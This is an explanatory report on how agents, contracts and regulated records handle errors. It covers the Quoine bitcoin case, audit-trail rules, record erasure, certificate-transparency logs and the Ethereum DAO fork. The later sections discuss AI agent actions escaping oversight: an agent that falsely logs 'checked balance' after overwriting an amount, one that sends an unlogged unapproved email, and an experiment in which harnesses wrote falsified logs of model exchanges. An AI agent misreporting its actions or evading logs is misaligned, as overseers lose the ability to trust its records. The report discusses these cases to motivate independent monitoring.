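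B2C2 lost on one point, its claim that Quoine held customers' coins on trust, as property it looked after for them. The trial judge had accepted this claim, but the Singapore Court of Appeal unanimously rejected it because Quoine had not shown an intention to create a trust. Quoine's database recorded how much it owed each customer, but its wallet did not have to hold matching coins, and Quoine bought more when it ran short. The court thought this was closer to a bank deposit, and did not decide whether anyone can hold bitcoin on trust.

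B2C2 was still entitled to the proceeds under its contract. But the trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the coins themselves, because bitcoin's price had risen so much that doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of any compensation to a later hearing.

An agent reconciling Quoine's accounts that morning would have had strong evidence of a malfunction and probably the access to reverse the trades. It should have paused trading if it had the authority, saved the logs, and alerted Quoine's managers and lawyers. They could then have asked B2C2 to agree to cancel the trades, or asked a court to decide.

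### Rules for contracts made by software

In the United States, the main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The term covers simple programs, such as an online shop's ordering page, as well as AI agents.

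Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose two companies agree to confirm every order with a second message, but only one does. Under the wording in the Code of Alabama's *Effect of change or error* (2015), that company can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the other would have caught by following the procedure.

Individuals have a further right under the Maine Statutes, among others. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may undo the error's effect if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 could use this right if the site took the order without a confirmation page. The shopper must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. For other errors, the ordinary law of mistake and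 the contract's terms apply.

None of this would have helped Quoine's customers, because no individual made an error while placing the orders. It also may not help a shopper whose AI agent types 100 by mistake, since the statute refers to an error made by the individual. A shopping agent should therefore check the quantity before it orders, and a selling agent should show the buyer the full order and ask for confirmation.

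In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. It covers automated systems, including those that may give different outputs for the same input. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The same rule applies to changing or ending a contract, so a company can't disown a termination notice merely because it didn't expect its agent to send one.

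Article 8, which is optional, softens this rule. The other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. In the guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes this as an exception to the principle that businesses bear the risk of what their systems do. Article 8 resembles Mance's approach, but it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and Quoine's irreversibility clause might have counted as such an agreement.

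Businesses can also divide these risks between themselves by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for this, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

### Lawful ways out of a signed contract

The details vary between countries, but common-law systems such as those of England, Singapore and most US states generally offer these four:

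| Way out | Who may use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed amendment** | All the parties together, through people with authority to sign and in the form the contract requires. | Changes the terms. The original stays on file. |
| **Rescission** | A party with a legal ground, such as having been misled. The right may be lost if an innocent third party has acquired the goods. | Undoes the contract from the start, so each side returns what it received. |
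| **Rectification** | Either party may ask, but a court or arbitrator must order it. | Corrects the document to match what the parties had agreed. |
| **Termination under its terms** | The party named in the termination clause, for the reasons and with the notice it requires. | Ends future obligations but usually leaves existing debts in place. |

Rectification often fits a clerical error best. Mance cited a Canadian judge's example of a typist who leaves out a clause on bad weather that both sides had agreed to. It would be unfair for either side to insist on the typed version.

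A void contract needs none of these, because there is nothing to end. But a party that wrongly treats a contract as void has usually broken it. Quoine took that risk when it reversed the trades and only later defended doing so.

### A wrong price in a supply contract

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent is checking an invoice for 1,000 valves. The signed contract sets the price at 52 dollars each, so the invoice is for 52,000 dollars. But the supplier's final quote was 25 dollars each, and the manufacturer accepted it by email. The agent can edit the contract file, propose an amendment, or withhold payment.

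Editing the manufacturer's copy of the file would not change what the two companies agreed or what the manufacturer owes. The supplier has its own copy, and if the companies signed digitally, the altered file would fail a signature check. The edit could also look like forgery and damage the manufacturer's case in court.

Withholding payment can be lawful, but it is risky. If the price is 52 dollars, the manufacturer would be in breach, and the supplier might stop deliveries. Even if the price is 25 dollars, the manufacturer owes 25,000 dollars. Some contracts let the buyer hold back the disputed part of an invoice if it gives notice in time. The agent should look for such a clause and report the deadline, but leave the decision to someone with authority over the contract.

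In most cases, the agent should prepare an amendment. It can draft a page that replaces 52 with 25 from the original date, attach the quote and the emails, and send everything to the contract manager. The manager may know something the agent doesn't, such as a later telephone agreement on a better valve at a higher price. If the supplier accepts the amendment, both sides sign it and keep the original. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer's lawyers can consider rectification. If payment falls due before then, the manager could pay in full while stating in writing that the manufacturer disputes the price and may reclaim the difference.

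The agent should do the same if the contract says 2.50 dollars and the error favours the manufacturer. The supplier could seek rectification in that case too, and if the manufacturer had noticed the error before signing, the contract might not be valid.

### The programmer test and language models

Most AI agents run on language models, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of text. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, the way Boonen wrote the fallback price. Suppose a company tells such an agent to buy motors as cheaply as possible. The agent finds a motor listed at 40 dollars that normally costs 4,000, and orders 500.

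It is unclear who counts as the programmer here. The model's developer has never heard of the seller, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions knew only that the company wanted low prices. On a strict reading of the majority's test, the company did not know about the mistake and could keep the motors, although it would lose them if a human buyer had noticed the error. After the first Quoine judgment, the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected that traders could gain this kind of immunity by automating. The majority replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. That works poorly for a language model, because its developer can foresee almost every type of mistake in general terms without having any particular sale in mind.

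Part of the test would still apply, because the majority also considered what the person running the program learned before the contract was made. If the company had told its agent to look for pricing errors, or had seen it exploit them in tests and kept using it, a court could find that the company had the knowledge the test requires.

The majority relied on the program being deterministic, but determinism alone would not connect a developer to what an AI agent buys. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. An operator can largely turn this off, so that the same input gives the same output, but the developer still would not know in advance what the agent would buy. Boonen was connected to the price of 10 bitcoin because he had chosen it.

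The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own". One option would be to use the agent's own records as evidence of what the company knew. If the agent wrote "this is probably a typo" before ordering, a court might treat the company as having known, much as it often does when an employee learns something at work. However, what a model writes about its reasons does not always match what produced its output, and companies would have an incentive to stop keeping such records. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule to its model law that would determine state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the question to judges.

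Mance's test would be easier to apply to a language model, because a court would ask whether a reasonable buyer who saw the listing would have recognised an error, and would not have to work out who or what had known about it. A reasonable buyer would clearly recognise an error if a 4,000-dollar motor were listed at 40 dollars, but at 3,000 dollars the motor might simply be on sale. The company should therefore instruct its agent to ask the seller to confirm any price far below the market rate before ordering, while both sides can still walk away.

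## Regulated records: correcting without overwriting

The courts in the Citibank and Quoine cases could work out who owed what because they had records of what each system had done and when. In some industries, regulators require firms to keep such records. US rules for drug trials and stockbrokers require a firm that corrects a record to keep the earlier version recoverable, but European privacy law sometimes requires a firm to destroy the old version and its copies. An agent that finds an error in a record needs to know which duty applies before it changes anything.

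### What the drug regulator requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, which covers records that its other regulations require, such as the results of a drug trial. The main provision, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires an audit trail. This is a log in which the software itself notes the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. The trail must be secure, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it. ("Closed system" here means that the people responsible for the records control who can use the software. The records in it may still be open.)

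The software has to write the audit trail independently of the user, since someone who falsified a result could otherwise falsify the log too. An agent with a direct connection to the database can accidentally defeat this protection, because in many systems the trial application writes the trail, and changes that bypass the application aren't recorded.

The audit trail does not have to capture every keystroke. When the FDA issued the rule, it said a trail should generally cover actions important enough to record in the electronic record itself, according to The FDA Group's *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*. Capturing too little is a more common mistake. Buta, writing for an association of pharmaceutical engineers, notes that many teams think they comply once they log who changed what and when. Such a log may omit the old value, in which case the change has obscured it.

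Part 11 does not require a reason for each change, but other rules do. FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* notes that a separate FDA regulation for laboratory studies requires any change to automated data entries to show the reason, the date and the person responsible. Under the international guideline ICH E6(R3), clinical trial systems should document the first entry and every later change or deletion, with the reason "where appropriate", according to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*. A complete trail therefore shows who made each change, when, the old and new values and, where the rules call for it, the reason.

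### A wrong weight in a clinical trial

Suppose a nurse at a trial clinic weighs a patient at 85 kg but types 58. The trial plan calls for 2 mg of the drug per kilogram, so the pharmacist gives the patient 116 mg instead of 170. A week later, an agent that checks the trial's data compares the entry with a scanned printout from the scale and finds the mistake.

The agent should not change the weight itself, because the clinic is normally responsible for its own data. It should send the clinic a query, which is a question attached to that field, and include the printout. The nurse then enters the right weight through the trial software and gives a reason. The audit trail for the field now looks like this:

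| Time | User | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:14 | Nurse Ortiz | (none) | 58 kg | First entry |
| 10 March, 15:40 | Nurse Ortiz | 58 kg | 85 kg | Digits swapped; scale printout reads 85 |

The form on the screen shows only the corrected value, 85, but the field's history shows both 85 and the original 58. A ledger displays the correcting entry beside the wrong invoice, but both systems preserve the same information.

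Now suppose the agent uses a database password to write 85 straight into the table. The row then looks like this:

| Patient | Weight | Entered by | Entered at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | 85 kg | Nurse Ortiz | 3 March, 09:14 |

The row shows the correct weight, but it falsely records that Nurse Ortiz entered 85 on 3 March. It also makes the pharmacist look careless, because an inspector would find a dose of 116 mg beside a weight that requires 170 mg, and nothing to show that the pharmacist had worked from a different number. The clinic would also lose a reason to check whether the nurse had swapped digits for other patients.

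A partial log is only a little better:

| Time | User | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 15:40 | data_service | Weight updated to 85 kg |

This would satisfy the teams that Buta describes, since it shows who, what and when. But the 58 is still gone, and "data_service" could be the agent, a script or any employee who knows the password.

If the trial's staff had already locked the database for the final analysis, the nurse could not make the correction either. Someone with authority to unlock the database would first have to decide whether to do so under the trial's written procedure, so the agent should send the evidence to that person too.

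### Two ways to keep a broker's records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its Rule 17a-4 used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC (2022) amended the rule to let them keep a full audit trail instead, and broker-dealers had to comply with the amendments from May 2023.

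Brokers had complained that they were paying for WORM systems that served no other purpose. Their staff worked in live databases that changed with every trade, and the WORM copies were snapshots that were hard to search. Even the SEC's examiners usually took records from the live systems. But they would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected someone had altered a record, so there is a strong reason to have one even if nobody looks at it for years.

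The SEC therefore required the audit trail to offer equivalent protection. The current text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires the trail to include every modification and deletion, its date and time, and anything else needed to re-create the original. Trade associations had asked for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because an examiner could not test that standard the way they can test an audit trail, by picking a changed record and asking the firm to produce the original.

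The rule requires the trail to identify the individual who made a change only "if applicable". The SEC added those words after a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. The firm must still log when the process acted, but the rule does not expressly require it to log which process acted or who started it. That may be enough for a script that does the same thing every night, but it is a poor fit for an AI agent, which might change a price because an employee asked it to or because it misread an email. A firm that wants to be able to explain such a change later should log the agent's identity, the instruction it was following and the person who gave it.

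The SEC also clarified when the trail has to begin. A broker must keep a blotter, a daily list of its trades and movements of cash and securities. The software may update the figures all day, but the rule requires a trail only for the finished daily record. An agent can therefore revise a running total at noon without leaving a trail, but the firm needs one if the agent changes the same figure in the finished blotter.

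### Disputed medical records

In drug trials and brokerages, the firm usually finds its own mistakes, but under the privacy rule for US health records, patients can ask for corrections too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) gives people the right to have a provider or insurer amend a record about them for as long as it keeps the record. The provider or insurer must answer a request within 60 days, according to Compliancy Group's *Do Patients Have the Right to Request Amendment of Their PHI?*.

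According to the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a provider that agrees to an amendment must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. The provider must also make reasonable efforts to send the amendment to people who the patient says have received the information and need the correction. For instance, if a hospital has wrongly told a specialist that a patient has no allergies, the specialist could still prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to if the hospital corrects only its own file.

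The provider may refuse to amend a record it did not create, though Bricker Graydon lists an exception if the patient has reason to think the record's creator can no longer act on the request. If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. *§ 164.526(d)(4)*, on myctrl.tools, requires the provider to link the request, the refusal, the patient's statement and any rebuttal to the record, as appropriate. The next doctor can then see that the entry is disputed and read both sides.

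An agent with no authority to correct a record can still attach its evidence as a comment, if the system allows comments.

### When altering a record is a crime

A firm can break these rules through carelessness, but the federal offence in 18 U.S.C. 1519 requires intent. It applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Civic Source's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* gives the maximum sentence as 20 years in prison.

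Congress wrote Section 1519 to close gaps in older statutes. According to Proskauer, courts had read one of them to cover only obstruction closely tied to a pending court case. When employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents, prosecutors had to charge people with persuading others to shred, because the statute they used did not cover destroying documents oneself. Section 1519 covers both. It also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so the investigation need not have started.

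In the trial example, a data clerk who overwrites the 58 just to tidy the file does not commit this offence, but a clinic manager who orders the same edit to stop the FDA from discovering the low dose probably does. Following the proper procedure would not protect the manager if the manager invented the reason for the change, because the statute also covers false entries.

An agent often can't tell whether its manager is honest. If asked to "clean up the weights before Thursday's inspection", it should send queries to the clinic and let the clinic make corrections that leave the old values readable. This doesn't harm an honest manager, and it preserves the evidence if the manager is dishonest.

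### Duties to erase

All of these rules favour keeping the old version, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can favour removing it. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to hold it no longer than they need it. People can have errors about themselves corrected, and in some situations they can have the data erased, for example if they withdraw the consent that the organisation relied on. There are exceptions, including for data that another law requires the organisation to keep, so a patient could not normally use the GDPR to remove a weight from a trial's audit trail while drug law still required the sponsor to keep it.

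Retention periods are easy to misread because some set the earliest date for deletion and others the latest. Rule 17a-4 sets minimum periods, such as six years for blotters, three for business messages and the life of the firm for its articles of incorporation. After that, the broker may delete the record, but the rule doesn't require it to. Under the GDPR, an organisation must erase or anonymise personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same record. EU anti-money-laundering rules require firms to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves, after which the GDPR may require deletion. An agent that finds "retention: 5 years" in a file's properties needs to know whether that is the earliest date for deletion, the latest, or both.

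Criminal records are the clearest case in which a correcting entry is the wrong remedy. When a US court seals a record, the public generally can't see it, but courts and police often still can. Expungement usually goes further, and in some states the record is physically destroyed, although states define both terms differently. Suppose an agent maintains a database for a background-check company, and a court expunges someone's theft conviction. If the agent adds a line that reads "theft conviction, expunged", every employer who sees it will learn what the court wanted to conceal. The agent has to find the entry in the search index, saved reports and any audit trail that customers can read, and remove it wherever the order and the law require.

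### Erasing data from a blockchain

A firm can design an ordinary database to allow corrections and deletion. Deletion is very difficult on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers (nodes) hold in identical copies. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, completed guidelines on how the GDPR applies to blockchains. In them, the EDPB (2026) insists that organisations cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. Some commenters on the draft argued that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) called that view a misinterpretation.

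Correcting a record on a blockchain is easier than erasing it. In some cases an organisation can add a later transaction that cancels the wrong one, though the first stays visible. That is not enough if the person is entitled to erasure, because every node would have to change or delete its copy, and some might not. According to the guidelines, if nobody planned for deletion, the organisation may have to delete the whole blockchain.

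The board's main advice is therefore to keep personal data off the chain. An organisation that has to record something there should store the data in its own system and put only a proof of the data's existence on the chain. The proof can be a hash, a code that a program computes from the data and that nobody can easily convert back. However, someone could uncover the data behind a plain hash of "patient 014, 85 kg" by hashing each of the few hundred plausible weights until the codes matched. The organisation should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing it, and keep the salt secret. To erase the data later, it deletes both the data and the salt, and the code left on the chain should no longer identify anyone.

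Encrypting the data and later deleting the key works in a similar way, but the encrypted text stays on the chain, and someone may learn to break it decades from now. The safest method the board describes is a "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment. After the organisation deletes the data and a secret value, what remains on the chain cannot be used to recover or even recognise the original.

Under any of these methods, the chain still shows that a transaction took place, and other users can still verify the transactions around it. But nobody can use the chain to prove what the erased record contained, so anyone who relied on that record loses the evidence. The board accepts this loss, and recommends using a different technology if the organisation doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against change.

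If an agent puts a patient's name in a comment on a public blockchain, it probably can't remove the name later, whatever permissions it has. It should therefore check every free-text field for personal data before posting, and refuse to post if it finds any that the organisation has not approved.

### How software shows that a record is closed

Records systems give agents several signs that a record is closed or that someone has restricted its deletion, and an agent can miss any of them:

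| Sign | What it tells the agent | How the agent could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Status field**, such as "final" | Someone has declared the record complete. | Its query did not fetch that field. |
| **Signature** | A named person reviewed, approved or wrote the content as it then stood. | The signature is in another table or on a scanned page. |
| **Lock** | The software refuses changes. | It connected by a route that the lock doesn't cover. |
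| **Retention label** | Nobody may delete the record before a certain date, or someone must delete it after that date. | The label is on the folder, or was lost when someone copied the file. |
| **Legal hold** | Lawyers need the record for a dispute or investigation, so nobody may alter or delete it. | The lawyers announced the hold by email. |

A lock is the most obvious sign that a record is closed, because the agent's attempt to write fails. Part 11 requires software to check that a user has authority to alter a record and, where appropriate, to enforce the order of steps, for example by refusing a doctor's sign-off until the nurse has entered the weight. But the SEC's 2022 change made locks a less reliable guide. A WORM system rejects changes to a finished blotter, while a system with an audit trail may accept and log them.

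Signatures are easier to overlook, and overlooking one can mislead people about who is responsible. If an agent changes a patient's recorded weight after a doctor has signed off the visit, the doctor's name may remain under a number the doctor never saw. The agent should check for signatures on the whole visit as well as on the field, and ask for a new signature after any correction.

Legal holds are probably the easiest to miss, because lawyers can impose one without changing anything in the record. Suppose a broker's agent deletes messages every Friday once their three-year retention period has ended. On Tuesday, a customer threatens to sue, and the firm's lawyers email the staff to keep everything about that customer's account. The messages are still labelled for deletion on Friday, so the agent deletes them. The firm has now lost evidence, and a court may penalise the firm even though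 the agent didn't intend to obstruct anyone. The firm should keep a list of current holds that the agent can read. The agent should check the list immediately before each deletion and delete nothing if it is unavailable.

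## Append-only ledgers: certificate logs and the Ethereum fork of 2016

An inspector who reads a firm's audit trail has to trust the firm's own software. An append-only ledger requires less trust, since outsiders can check that nobody has changed or removed an old entry. Public logs of website certificates work this way, and so do blockchains. But people can still override these ledgers. In 2016, most of the people who ran Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, changed its software to take back money that its rules had already let someone withdraw.

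### How certificate logs work

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to whoever controls the bank's web address. Browsers trust dozens of organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue these files. In 2011, intruders broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued certificates for google.com. Someone then used them to spy on Gmail users in Iran. There was no public list of issued certificates where Google could have spotted them.

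Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google began developing soon afterwards, provides such lists. The first standard, RFC 6962, appeared in 2013, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* sets out its successor, RFC 9162. An authority sends each new certificate to one or more logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a set time. Chrome and several other browsers reject certificates that lack these timestamps, so an authority has to log its certificates for them to work in those browsers. The bank can then check every new entry for certificates it never ordered.

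A log does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and nothing in the log marks the certificate as bad. If the bank finds a bad certificate, it asks the authority to revoke it, but the entry stays in the log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the logging into the certificate itself, partly because signatures designed to resist quantum computers are large, so logging separately adds a lot of data.

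### Catching a rewritten entry

A log's operator condenses all the entries into one short code, called a hash. Changing any entry changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that have the same hash.

The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. The whole structure is a Merkle tree. In the standard's notation, the hash of an entry *d* is HASH(0x00 || *d*) and the hash of a pair is HASH(0x01 || left || right), where || means joining the data end to end. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries, d0 to d6:

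```
               new root
             /          \
           k              l
         /   \          /   \
        g     h        i     j
       / \   / \      / \    |
      a   b c   d    e   f   |
      |   | |   |    |   |   |
     d0  d1 d2  d3  d4  d5  d6
```

To prove that the log contains d3, the operator supplies *c*, *g* and *l*. The checker hashes d3 to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* into *h*, then *g* and *h* into *k*, and then *k* and *l* into the root. If the result matches the root that the operator published, d3 is in the log. The checker can verify this inclusion proof without seeing the other six entries.

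A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had only three entries. That root was the hash of *g* and *c*. The operator sends the bank *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The bank first combines *g* and *c*, which should give the old root. It then combines *c* and *d* into *h*, *g* and *h* into *k*, and *k* and *l* into what should be the new root. If both results match, the first three entries are the same as before.

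Now suppose that d1 is a certificate an intruder obtained for the bank's address, and the operator quietly replaces it with a harmless one. This changes *b*, and therefore also *g*, *k* and the new root. The operator has to send the bank some value for *g*, and neither choice works:

| The bank's check | Operator sends the original *g* | Operator sends the altered *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the old root | Matches the root the bank saved | **Does not match** |
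| Rebuild the new root | **Does not match** | Matches the root the operator published |

Without a full copy of the old log, the bank can't tell which of the three entries changed or what it used to contain. But the operator has signed two roots that it cannot prove consistent, which gives browser makers good reason to stop trusting the log. Consistency proofs are also small. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, so a billion entries need no more than 31, or about a kilobyte.

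All of this detects rewriting but does not prevent it. The operator can still edit its own files, and nobody will notice unless someone saved an earlier root and asks for a proof. The operator could also keep two trees, one with the intruder's certificate to show the victims' browsers and one without it to show the bank. Each tree would pass every check on its own. Clients can catch this only by comparing the roots they have received, and Laurie and colleagues left the method out of the standard.

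Logs of AI agents' actions have the same weakness. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that runs agents on a personal computer and records their actions in a Merkle tree. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each). The agents cannot edit the log through the program, but anyone with full administrator rights on the computer could stop the program, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A company that gives an agent such rights should send each new root to a system that the agent can't reach.

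### What an intact log cannot show

A Merkle tree protects false entries as well as true ones. If a bookkeeper types 1,000 instead of 100, the proofs will still show that the entry reads 1,000.

In 2025, a bug in Stellar, a blockchain for payments, corrupted 478 entries and went unnoticed for 35 days, according to Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem*. Stellar's software moves some entries to an archive and restores them when needed, but the bug made it archive outdated versions. The foundation's *Addressing state archival inconsistencies* gives the example of an account that holds 10 and receives 15. The balance should be 25, but after the entry is archived and restored, the ledger records 10. The permanent fix required a new version of the software, which the network's operators had to vote on. An agent would have found the mistake by adding up the payments,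 but not by checking the hashes alone.

An event that nobody recorded is harder to find. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of why. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one version of events, the agent sent three emails, all approved. In another, it also sent a fourth without approval and did not log it. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so no test of the log alone can tell them apart, however well the company has signed and hashed it. If the mail server kept its own log, that log would list four emails in the second version. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the company's claim, but proving the claim requires a record of every email from a system that the agent could not bypass.

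Zhao also mentions an experiment in which Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of failure (*Hearsay*, 2026). They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and usually write the only log of what happened. They gave a programming harness called aider a hash chain, which ties each log entry to the one before it by a hash, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

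The hash chain flagged none of the 28, because aider had hashed the false logs just as it would have hashed true ones. The researchers also kept a log outside aider of everything that passed between it and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the integrity of agent logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Aider's false logs would have reached the hash-chained level.

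That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing logs before starting 84 new runs, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another programming harness, accepts one tool call at a time. It refused any message in which the model sent several at once, and logged neither the message nor the refusal. On 19 of its 28 runs in this set, SWE-agent refused a message for this reason or because of an invalid input, and the logs gave no sign that anything was missing.

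An outside log can also miss tampering. In a further test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the false result also entered the outside log of the model's messages. The researchers caught the change because they were separately logging the exit code, a number that the test program had returned to the operating system. Whoever keeps the outside log could also rewrite it. For the 84 runs, the company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the researchers' log exactly.

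In the invoice example, an agent might log "checked balance" when it had actually overwritten the amount. The company should compare the agent's log with one that the database server writes and the agent cannot edit.

### How final is a blockchain payment?

Certificate logs rely on outsiders to punish an operator who rewrites them. Blockchains have many operators, and their software makes rewriting expensive.

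On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add a block of transactions about every ten minutes by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Each block contains a hash of the one before, and the software follows the chain that took the most computing work to build. Someone who buys a car with bitcoin could secretly build a rival chain in which the payment never happened, and publish it once it contained more work than the real one. The payment is never completely final, but it becomes harder to reverse with every block that follows.

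Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated the risk in the 2008 paper proposing the system. If the car buyer controls 10 per cent of the computing power and the seller waits for one block after the payment, the buyer finds one ninth of a block on average while the honest miners find that block. The buyer has a 10.5 per cent chance of finding at least one block in that time and drawing level, which Nakamoto counted as success. In the other 89.5 per cent of cases, the buyer is one block behind and has a one-in-nine chance of ever catching up, which adds 9.9 percentage points and brings the total risk to about 20.5 per cent. The risk falls below 0.1 per cent if the seller waits for five blocks, but if the buyer controls 30 per cent, the seller has to wait for 24 blocks to get the same assurance.

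These figures also assume that honest miners all follow the same rules. On Litecoin, a similar currency, miners with outdated software built 13 invalid blocks in April 2026 before the other miners overtook them, according to index.vn. Someone who accepted a payment after six blocks, a common rule of thumb, could have lost it.

Ethereum has replaced miners with validators, who deposit ether, its currency, as a stake. The validators vote on a checkpoint about every six and a half minutes. A checkpoint is normally final once validators with at least two thirds of the stake have voted for it and then for the next one.

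To finalise a conflicting history, validators with two thirds of the stake would have to vote for it too. If the total stake is 30 million ether, each history needs votes worth 20 million, so validators with at least 10 million must have voted for both. Their signed votes prove the offence, and the software destroys a share of their stake. That share rises with the total stake involved in offences at about the same time, and reaches 100 per cent when the total is a third of all stake. Reverting a finalised checkpoint would therefore cost the guilty validators at least 10 million ether.

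An agent that ships goods for ether can ask Ethereum's software for the latest finalised block and wait until that block or an earlier one includes the payment. On Bitcoin, the agent's operator has to choose how many blocks to wait for, and should choose more for larger payments.

A statute determines when a bank's wire transfer is final, but a blockchain's rules are in its software, which the people who run it can replace. Ethereum's community did this a year after the blockchain launched, when it still used miners.

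### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it raised ether worth about 150 million dollars, roughly 14 per cent of all ether in existence. Investors could withdraw their share, but the program sent them the ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June, someone made a withdrawal using a program that repeated the request each time it received ether. Because the recorded balance had not yet changed, the DAO paid again each time. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly 50 million dollars.

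The attacker could not spend the ether yet because The DAO's rules kept withdrawn ether in a separate copy of the fund for about a month. Ethereum's users spent that month arguing about whether to take it back.

Supporters of a reversal pointed out that thousands of investors had lost money to what most people would call theft. Because the ether was still locked up, taking it back would not hurt anyone who had accepted it in good faith. Ethereum's developers also planned to move to validators, which would give anyone with that much ether a lot of votes.

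Opponents replied that Ethereum had worked correctly and only the DAO was faulty. They warned that if the community rescued this fund, governments and other investors would ask for exceptions too. The DAO's terms also gave its code priority over any written description of it, and in an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward for using a feature of the program. This resembles the argument in the Quoine case that people who let software trade for them must accept what it does. But the argument is weaker here, because the attacker, unlike B2C2's programmer, set out to exploit a bug.

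The developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction that moved the money. They dropped this plan after researchers showed that attackers could use it to flood miners with transactions that took effort to process but paid no fee. In an informal July poll that counted votes by ether held, 87 per cent of the vote favoured a full reversal, but the voters held less than a tenth of all ether.

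On 20 July, most miners switched to new software. At block 1,920,000, it moved about 12 million ether, including the attacker's 3.6 million, into a program that paid investors 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens they held. Every earlier block stayed in place, although people often call the fork a rollback. Anyone can still read the attacker's withdrawals and the later transfer, which the old rules would not have allowed. The fork was therefore closer to a correcting entry than to an overwrite. A similar change today would not require validators to revert a finalised checkpoint, so the penalty for reverting one would not prevent it.

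Some miners kept running the old software, and their chain survives as Ethereum Classic. On that chain, the attacker kept the ether. Everyone who held ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. At first, a payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so people could lose coins they had not meant to send. An agent that looks up who owned some ether after the fork has to know which chain the question is about.

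Ethereum Classic's supporters had refused to reverse the theft, but its transactions proved no more final than Ethereum's. The chain had far fewer miners, which made it cheap to attack, and in August 2020 someone replaced more than 3,000 of its blocks and spent the same coins twice.

### Later freezes and rollbacks

In May 2025, an attacker took about 223 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Blockworks reported that Sui's validators changed a configuration file to make their software reject the attacker's transactions. This froze about 160 million dollars without a vote. Mysten Labs, the company behind Sui's software, proposed code for a recovery transaction that would skip the signature checks, but withdrew it within hours after complaints.

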